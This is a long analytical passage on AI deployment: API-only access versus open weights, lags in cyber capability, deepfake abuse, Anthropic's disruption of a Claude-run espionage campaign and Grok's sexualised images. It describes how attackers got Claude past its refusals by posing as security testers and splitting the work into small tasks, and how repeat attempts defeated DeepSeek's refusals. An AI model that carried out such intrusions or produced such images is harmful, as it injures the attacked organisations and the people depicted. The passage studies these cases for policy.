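Outsiders could not investigate further because only OpenAI held the records. "Hundreds" is hard to interpret without knowing how many people OpenAI investigated, how many it wrongly suspected, and whether the number covers customers or the users of their products. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), the API had tens of thousands of developers and was producing 4.5 billion words a day. In 2022 OpenAI was still only exploring ways to share statistics on incidents,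 although its own *Best practices for deploying language models* recommend that developers publicly disclose what they learn about misuse.

### What outside researchers could study

Researchers got much more from the API than they had from GPT-2's staged release. Within months of the launch, more than 15 universities had joined OpenAI's academic programme, some with several projects. Shevlane lists studies of GPT-3's mathematics, its truthfulness and its bias against Muslims, all done through the API. Early users also got better code from the model than OpenAI's own staff had.

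But their access depended on OpenAI's permission and covered only what OpenAI chose to offer. The academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants in 2020, and OpenAI gave priority to work on fairness and representation. Shevlane identifies five limits on what researchers could do once they had access:

- Quotas forced them to ration experiments, and one student had to plan hers around a monthly reset.
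- They could not see the weights or the model's internal activity as it processed a request.
- They could fine-tune the model on new examples from late 2021, but could not alter particular parts of it to test what those parts did.
- They could not search the training data, so they could not tell whether an impressive answer was new or copied from the web.
- They could not compare versions from different points in training.

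Some of the limits on researchers were unnecessary. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send OpenAI an analysis program, and OpenAI could run it on the private model and return the results. OpenAI could also have offered a search tool for the training data. Either would have helped researchers without giving them a copy of the weights.

The limits gave researchers a reason to build their own models, as the limits on GPT-2 had. Leahy's group, EleutherAI, wanted academics with little money to be able to study how such models work inside. BigScience, the research community that built BLOOM, likewise complained that GPT-3's training data was unavailable. Researchers also still depend on the vendor. A later version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who looks for dangerous flaws without permission risks losing the account needed to find them.

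### One company in charge

GPT-3's API-only release prompted the first full version of the platform-control objection. One company decided which uses were acceptable, saw all the traffic, limited what outsiders could study and earned money from every request. Customers could ask it to reconsider but could not appeal to an independent body.

The usual reply is that API-only access can improve safety even if it also gives the developer control and revenue. Shevlane also questions whether open release would spread power at all. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they have no say over how others use it. He adds that some technologies mainly help those who are already powerful; an employee, for example, cannot install a surveillance system to monitor the boss. A government can also regulate a few hosted services more easily than thousands of private copies, much as it requires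 shops to check the age of people buying alcohol.

These replies are only partly convincing. Surveillance is a favourable example for Shevlane, but a general text model has far more uses for small firms and researchers. API customers also had no collective say over the rules. Regulation could provide one, but during these years OpenAI largely wrote its own rules. One of its employees told Shevlane that small companies should not be making such decisions but had to while there were no decent regulations or norms.

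It is more useful to ask what each control did:

| Control | Contribution to safety | Contribution to OpenAI's business |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights private | Made bans and rule changes enforceable | Made customers pay for access |
| Usage quotas | Curbed spam | Limited computing costs; made copying harder |
| Review before launch | Kept out or changed risky products | Cost some sales; revealed customers' plans |
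| Exclusive licence to Microsoft | Neither company gave one | Brought in a fee; strengthened the partnership |
| Keeping usage statistics private | Perhaps made monitoring harder to evade | Kept rivals from seeing which uses were popular |

The safety case is strongest for the private weights and the review. Revenue alone does not easily explain why OpenAI turned away paying customers in politics, adult content and other areas, though it may partly have been protecting its reputation. Because the weights were private, people whom OpenAI expelled could not simply download an equivalent. In February 2022, 20 months after the launch, EleutherAI's largest open alternative had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. The evidence shows that OpenAI interrupted misuse, but not how much harm this prevented, because nobody knows how many of the expelled users turned to weaker models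 or other vendors.

The safety case is weakest for the exclusive licence and the unpublished statistics. OpenAI could have kept every safeguard while publishing how many accounts it closed and why, and the share of requests for each kind of use.

OpenAI clearly had platform control, but there is little evidence from these years that this entrenched its market position. Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel soon sold similar models through their own APIs. Both had rules very similar to OpenAI's, and AI21's terms of use often linked the company's own name to OpenAI's charter by mistake. The main obstacle for new competitors was the cost of training such a model, which OpenAI's access rules did not create.

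OpenAI had discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots, then launched its own, ChatGPT, in November 2022. This shows how a vendor can keep customers out of a market on safety grounds and later enter it first. It is poor evidence that OpenAI planned to reserve the best product for itself, because the company had relaxed its review by the time ChatGPT launched.

ChatGPT also made hosted access familiar to the public. By the time of *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* (2023), OpenAI offered its models through both an app and an API. API-only deployment became usual for the strongest American models, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

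## Open weights, from LLaMA in 2023 to Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of text models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. OpenAI kept GPT-3 and its successors on its own computers, but Meta let researchers at universities, public bodies, charities and companies apply to download LLaMA's weights. Meta considered each application separately and allowed only non-commercial research. These restrictions failed after about a week, which supports Solaiman's doubts about gated downloads.

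Somebody then posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. People shared them over BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also supplies it to others, so there was no central copy for Meta to delete. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but these could not remove copies from private computers. The model is still easy to find. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) starts his timeline of key open-weight models with LLaMA and links to a copy of the largest version, hosted by an account that is not Meta's.

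### Why nobody can undo a release

Meta also lost control of what people built around the model. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Days later a Stanford group fine-tuned the same version to follow instructions for less than $600, using examples it had generated with an OpenAI model. The model Meta had offered to selected researchers was awkward to use, but within three weeks outsiders had the means to turn it into a cheap chatbot. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to consider what people might do with the model using tools that don't exist yet.

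Safeguards inside an open-weight model do not help much, even before anyone fine-tunes them away. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

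A developer that publishes weights too early cannot correct the mistake. This is a good reason to wait when the risks are unclear, but a weaker reason to withhold weights permanently.

The harm from the LLaMA leak is hard to estimate because Meta could not see what people did with their copies. Companies already sold access to text generators of similar quality, so spammers had alternatives. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially, which suggests Meta did not regard the leak as a disaster.

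### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its twelve-day delay

By 2026, some developers of open-weight models offered them as hosted services before releasing the weights. On 23 October, the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the strongest model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. Customers could use it immediately through Moonshot's apps and API, and the company promised the weights by 4 November. It met that deadline, and the next day TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

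Such a short delay can be enough for outsiders to test a model. Moonshot released its previous model, Kimi K3, the same way in July, with 11 days between the hosted launch and the deadline for releasing the weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used the time to examine K3's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the deadline.

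The evaluators asked K3 to write code to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. However, it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help. Defenders had this public warning four days before attackers had the weights, which left little time to act on it.

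There was no comparable warning about K3.1 Pro, the more dangerous model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) appeared on 8 December, 34 days after the weights were released. On three new simulated networks with stronger security, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. AISI called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach that level. Officials may have tested it privately in October, but system administrators could not have acted on unpublished results.

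The delay also had a commercial use, because for twelve days only Moonshot could sell access to K3.1 Pro. After that, any company with enough chips could host the model, subject to Moonshot's licence. A company with no interest in safety might well have chosen the same schedule, although this does not show that the delay was a sales tactic.

### Removing the cyberattack material

Moonshot's other, more unusual precaution was to remove material about cyberattacks from the training data, so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

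| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Writing an exploit depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying hard to improve, so a filter on one subject probably cannot do much more without damaging the product.

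Moonshot's aim was modest, and by its own figures it succeeded. The filtered model scored below DeepSeek's, which people could already use, while the unfiltered version would have set a record for open-weight models. AISI's later result was less favorable, because K3.1 Pro did set a record on those networks.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) complained in October that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights came out. This is a slight overstatement, because outsiders could already run public tests through the API. They still can't check the comparison that matters here, because Moonshot never released the unfiltered version.

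Filtering is still harder to undo than refusals, because someone must supply the missing knowledge, whereas removing refusals only requires training the model to comply more readily. K3.1 Pro's size makes retraining even harder. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Most amateurs could not retrain a model that large, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could.

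### How far behind open-weight models are

A restriction on a closed model loses much of its value once anyone can download an equivalent, so the length of that lag matters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured it using an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 64 days, 12 of which were due to Moonshot's delay.

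By 3 December the figure had risen to 93 days, only because K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model 29 days later. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had trailed by 71 days, Kimi K3 by 95 and DeepSeek-R1 by 130. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

These figures can understate how long a closed model stays ahead, because Raschka counts from the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one, and that closed model may be considerably better. The 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B are counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But in its own comparison, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. Anyone deciding how long to restrict GPT-4o would have needed the seven-month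 figure.

Other general measures put the lag at about four months. Epoch AI found that it has averaged four months since January 2026 on its index of overall ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which compares the length of task that models can complete, put it at about 4.4 months. But the choice of tests makes a large difference. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 tests, gives 4 to 6 months for public tests and 8 to 10 months for private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The lag may be shorter on public tests because developers tune their models to them, or because the questions were in the training data.

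AISI tested models' hacking ability in two ways in July. In one test, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The other test was the 32-step network attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly worse than the strongest American closed models.

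By October, GLM-5.3 had become the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares it with the closed models. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that it matched the top closed models of "6-7 months ago". Its weights had been public since August, so if Epoch AI counted back from October, the lag at release was closer to four or five months.

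| Measured by | Kind of ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | Best available | 4 months |
| Mozilla, 2026 | Length of tasks | Best available | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
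| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The lag seems to be somewhat longer for hacking than for general ability. The news site The Decoder connects K3's weak results with an accusation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, K3 would have learned general skills from Fable's answers but less about hacking, since safeguards on closed models block many hacking requests. The accusation alone does not prove this, and K3.1 Pro's much higher score three months later suggests that any such handicap doesn't last. AISI found a wider gap on long attacks, which require hours of planning, than on short tasks, though it has fewer tests of long attacks and treats them as weaker evidence.

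AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its hacking results, and biology could differ from hacking in either direction. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b almost matched OpenAI's best closed model on a biology test, which suggests that book knowledge reaches open-weight models quickly. But a developer can leave the relevant papers out of the training data, and may lose less by doing so than Moonshot did with hacking, because most customers have no use for that knowledge.

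### How much time a restriction can buy

Suppose open-weight models take five months to match a closed model at hacking. Restricting the closed model for two months can give defenders a two-month head start, but restricting it for a year gives them only about five months, because attackers can then download an equivalent. For the remaining seven months, the restriction keeps out only people who can neither run the open-weight model themselves nor pay someone to host it without safeguards.

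Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks GLM-5.3 reached the same level as Mythos Preview, so on his view the defensive window lasted roughly four months.

A vendor can lengthen the window by giving defenders access before public release. Published lags are measured from a closed model's public release, but as Raschka points out, laboratories may have had equally strong private models before then. Any access defenders get during that time adds to the lag. Restricting access may also lengthen the window by slowing down rivals who rely on distillation, because they cannot query the model. This would also protect the vendor from competition, so the vendor has a commercial reason to restrict access even without a safety benefit.

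The lag between open-weight models and the leading closed ones may not stay the same. AISI estimated the lag in hacking at six to ten months for most of 2025, but at four to seven months in July 2026. It said then that it could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent leap by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December, it judged that the gap had "broadly held", which meant that open-weight models had made much of the same leap within months.

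### Deepfake abuse

The harm from open weights is easiest to see in sexual images of real people made without their consent. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI offered one of them, DALL-E 2, only as a hosted service. The company filtered sexual material out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, checked the finished images, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some explicit pictures past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people.

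Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion that August, after a beta test, with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit images. Users could switch the filter off, and Stability AI had no practical way to enforce the licence. The training data contained a substantial amount of sexual material, including images of child abuse, and the company did not publicly report any testing for this kind of misuse. Early abusers mostly targeted celebrities. In September, a technique called DreamBooth let users teach the model a person's appearance from three to five photographs, which made anyone with a social media account a possible target.

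Reports of child sexual exploitation that involved generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 at the American hotline. The figures also cover other abuses, such as written guides to grooming, and do not separate open-weight models from hosted ones.

This comparison is good evidence that OpenAI's precautions worked and Stability AI's did not. It cannot show how much of the difference came from hosting, because OpenAI had also cleaned its training data. A comparison with an open-weight model trained on clean data would better test what hosting adds.

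Kamachee and colleagues studied every general-purpose video generator from 2024 or later that had more than 10,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, a set of ten families of open-weight models. They looked at more than 50 sites and groups, most of which did not allow counting. They then counted search results for each model on three ordinary and three sexual Reddit forums, on the model- and image-sharing site Civitai, and in an archive of Civitai material.

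A few models dominated. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 16 per cent of the results on the ordinary Reddit forums and 40 per cent on the sexual ones, and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion for 24 and 46 per cent. Wan accounted for 94 per cent of the actual sexual videos on Civitai, but also 91 per cent of the other videos, so much of its share there reflects its general popularity.

The counts include sexual videos that show no real person, which Kamachee and colleagues treat as a stand-in for abuse. The sample also contains only open-weight models, so it cannot be used to measure the share of abuse from hosted ones. xAI's Grok, for instance, was a hosted model when users produced sexual images of real people with it.

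Kamachee and colleagues mainly criticize developers who train a realistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual material, add too few safeguards afterwards, and publish the weights. They also blame sharing sites that leave up models designed for abuse. No safeguard would stop everybody, but they argue that making abuse harder still reduces the number of victims. That is plausible for a crime in which many offenders are unskilled and rely on ready-made apps.

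The history of these image generators also supports hosted testing before a developer publishes weights. While hosting a model, the developer can see what people try to make with it and, if the filters fail, retrain it on cleaner data before anyone else has a copy. But testing helps only if the developer looks for the right problem. Stability AI held a beta test and reportedly did not check for this abuse.

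### What openness offers

AISI's list of the benefits of open weights is more persuasive because AISI exists to look for dangers. Besides privacy and customisation, the list includes stability, since no vendor can change or retire a model that users run themselves. Researchers can also study the weights directly, and some of AISI's own safety work depends on this.

Open-weight models can also cost less to use. AISI calculated that, at the developers' list prices, one long run at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, though, and cheap runs help attackers as well as defenders. Low prices also put pressure on closed vendors to charge less.

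Mozilla emphasises control. Its examples include a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone with no signal. These examples strongly support letting people own models, but they are weaker support for publishing the weights of the most capable general-purpose model available, because the projects use small, specialised models. Few people could run K3.1 Pro at home, since it would need 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter.

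Openness can help with defence too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which studies AI risk, considers this overstated because hospitals cannot change their methods within a week, as ransomware gangs can. Both can be right, since a technology company with its own security engineers is much better placed to use an open-weight model than a hospital is.

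Most of the research benefits would survive a delay of several months, because a model's inner workings are still worth studying after newer models come out. Private users and small businesses would lose more, because they would have to use a weaker model or send their data to a vendor.

### The dispute over marginal risk

The history of Stable Diffusion supports Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 conclusion about fake sexual images. They also thought the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws was low, partly because defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. Defenders can still do that, but later evidence shows a weakness in this argument.

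Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the time between a security fix being published and reaching users' computers. The Firefox browser's source code is public, so attackers can read a fix before most people have installed it. Lee used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had found these flaws first, but that did not protect users who were still waiting for the update.

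Lambert replies that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since the criminal must still get people to visit a prepared website. Defenders can also adapt by shortening the wait for updates, and Kapoor and colleagues' test requires an analyst to consider this. Still, $1,000 is a low price for work that used to require a skilled specialist, and it is now hard to call the added risk low.

Earlier in the autumn, Lambert had gone further, writing that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden collapse. His main evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3. A wave of serious software flaws followed, which people called "Black October". On 30 October Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and that "fine"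 was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software.

Neither the quiet month nor the bad one is strong evidence either way. A month is a short time to build a criminal operation around a new model, as it was after GPT-2. Fixes were already under way for many of the flaws disclosed in October, so the disclosures partly reflect defenders' work. Lambert does not identify which models found the flaws, and closed models may have found many of them.

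The answer also depends on the baseline. K3.1 Pro may add little to what attackers could already do with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and some researchers have used small open-weight models to repeat findings by Mythos Preview. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one released, open-weight models can go from K3's 33 per cent to K3.1 Pro's 81 per cent in three months without any single release seeming to matter much. Tse and colleagues warned about this cumulative effect.

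Better evidence would have to come from investigators who record which models attackers used, because Z.AI has no logs of GLM-5.3 running on someone else's computer.

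## Misuse of hosted models: an espionage campaign on Claude and image abuse on Grok

Meta could not switch off LLaMA once people had copied it. A vendor that hosts its model can still act after misuse has begun, but only if it is willing and able to. In September 2025 Anthropic found spies among the users of Claude, closed their accounts and warned organisations they had attacked. The following January xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let its chatbot Grok publicly post sexualised pictures of real women and children for over a week before it limited the feature.

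### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and disclosed it in November.

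The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software. They chose the targets, and Claude then did most of the work of finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the pace and number of requests. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up passwords, so the attackers had to check its results.

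Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers got around the refusals by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by dividing the operation into small tasks that looked harmless in isolation. Anthropic eventually detected them from their sustained activity across many requests, which it could see because it hosts Claude.

Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its automatic detection of hacking and began developing systems to catch such attacks earlier.

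Banning the group's Claude accounts could not remove it from networks it had already entered, and Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to those networks to other teams. Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went unnoticed.

### What outsiders could check

Security specialists disagreed about how much the report proved. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. The 80 to 90 per cent figure covers only the work that came afterwards. Klein thought that without Claude the operation would have needed a team of about ten people.

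Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organisations look for the same intruder. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited the company with disclosing the attacks but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to intervene.

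A day after publication, Anthropic also corrected the speed it had reported, from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. Readers could not have found this mistake themselves, which is a good reason to treat the other figures as rough.

The evidence against China is suggestive, though most of it is private. Klein mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would choose an American model whose vendor would probably notice them, and suggested they wanted attention. A simpler explanation is that they chose Claude because it was better at hacking than the open-weight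 models of the time.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack. Anthropic does benefit if people think hosted models are safer, and its report recommends using AI for cyber defence, which the company sells. But Meta had released open-weight models, so it had an interest too. Neither company's interest shows whether the campaign took place. Anthropic had to admit that spies had got past its safeguards, which is embarrassing for a company that sells itself on safety. That makes the basic story more believable than the precise share of the work attributed to Claude.

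Researchers at New York University had already used an OpenAI model to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, so other models could probably have done much of this work too. The bans deprived the group of a good tool and gave some victims a warning, but nobody has shown that the bans ended the group's spying.

### Millions of images in nine days

Grok has its own account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Users could ask it to alter a photograph of someone, and it would post the result publicly. Many asked it to remove women's clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. Some asked it to do the same with pictures of children.

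*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days. The *New York Times* team used one AI model to find images of women and another to decide whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

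The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample and scaled up the result. A third group, AI Forensics, gave only percentages in its earlier analysis, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
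| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% | 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |

The 1.8 million figure is safer because it is deliberately conservative. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so its total includes some pictures that were legal or that the person in them had asked for. None of the three percentages measures consent. The estimates also exclude anything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

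The Center's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error. Even 19,000 would be appalling for a feature that a large company ran in public.

For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and still images are not equivalent, but the difference in scale is large. Earlier tools also did not let a user post the result directly under a woman's own photograph.

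### Does a paywall identify people or only charge them?

On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell considerably. Citizen Digital's *Grok limits AI image editing to paid users after nudes backlash* notes that subscribers must provide credit card and personal details. This suggests a possible safety argument for the limit, since people may behave better if the company knows who they are, and the police can trace anyone who misuses the tool.

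Refuge, a British charity that helps victims of domestic abuse, accepted that the paywall might slightly reduce the volume of abusive images and make abusers easier to trace. It added that this was little comfort while conviction rates for intimate image abuse remained so low, and called the change "the monetisation of abuse". The British prime minister's office said the change turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

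Identification deters abuse only if the details are genuine, somebody acts on them, and users expect this. X did poorly on the first condition. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million, partly because anybody could buy its "verified" badge without a meaningful identity check. X is contesting the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will support the challenge. A card payment still leaves a record that police can use, but X published no evidence that it was using payment details to pursue abusers.

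The fall in volume doesn't show that identification deterred abuse, because a fee reduces use even if it identifies nobody. A better test would compare people who already subscribed before 8 January with free users. Those subscribers had given their details and paid the fee, so if identification deterred abuse, they should have made sexualised images less often than free users did. Only X has the data for this comparison.

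The restriction also had gaps. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "pretty leaky" and described it as an attempt to sell subscriptions. It is unclear whether many people subscribed as a result.

The paywall was a poorly targeted safeguard. It took image editing away from free users who had done nothing wrong, while an abusive subscriber could carry on. On 14 January, X stopped Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. That rule targeted the abuse without restricting other image editing. X introduced it only six days after the paywall, so it is hard to see why the company didn't start with it.

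### Later changes and slow regulators

The January block worked only in part. Grok's account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the separate app and website continued to make sexual images. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that WIRED found such images on Grok's platform in June. xAI removed the links WIRED had uncovered. Reuters found that Grok would make sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

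Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its case on the 12th. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists possible fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases Ofcom can also ask a court to block the site in Britain.

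Nine months later, Ofcom had reached no finding. In October, after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts see some pornography, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content so that it could move faster. The fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation.

The law also covered only part of the problem. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. The case therefore concerns X, although much of the remaining problem was in xAI's own app and website.

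European law had required X to look for such dangers in advance. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service without mentioning Grok. In one of them, X called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators don't enforce the old ones.

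### What Anthropic did that xAI did not

Misuse was harder for Anthropic to detect than for xAI, because Anthropic's attackers concealed their purpose while anyone could see Grok's output on X. A lack of information therefore cannot explain xAI's failure, at least after the first day or two.

For most of 2025, the team responsible for preventing Grok's major harms had two or three people, according to internal documents that the *Washington Post* obtained and Vergnolle cites. That would be a small team for a service with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users, and it may explain why the safeguards were weak before the surge. It is a poor excuse for the response afterwards, since a company can turn off one feature while it works out what to do.

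It is harder to prove that xAI was not willing enough to stop the abuse, but there are signs of it. Musk helped to popularise the feature. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. When the paywall appeared, the prime minister's office said that "X can move swiftly when it wants to do so", according to TechSpot.

Anthropic's safety and business interests aligned, because banning a few spies cost it almost nothing in sales and protected its reputation with corporate customers. The case is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if the misuse brought in a lot of money. xAI was closer to that situation and handled it badly.

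Hosting made a difference even in the Grok case, which is sometimes used to argue that it makes none. X's rule of 14 January applied to everyone who used Grok's account, including people who had already abused it. Stability AI could not impose such a rule on the copies of Stable Diffusion on its users' computers. xAI could have introduced the same rule before the surge, and most of the harm came from its failure to do so.

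### What threat reports can measure

Vendors that look for misuse usually publish selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. Its cases include criminals who stole data for extortion, a network of fake dating apps, systems for monitoring dissidents, and an espionage operation with apparent links to the Russian state that mainly targeted Ukrainian and other European organisations. Anthropic had stopped one group from using Claude, but the largely automated method it described in November 2025 had since spread to every type of attacker it investigated.

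In one case, criminals stole an API key, a code that gives software access to a customer's account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stolen keys are a problem for any restriction based on identity, including a paywall or a trusted access tier, because they let a thief use the account of a customer the vendor has already checked.

OpenAI and Google publish similar reports. The Stack describes an OpenAI report from October 2025 that included cases of attackers using its models to develop fairly basic malware. OpenAI classified the attackers' behaviour using a standard catalogue of attack techniques, which made the report easier for other defenders to use than Anthropic's espionage report.

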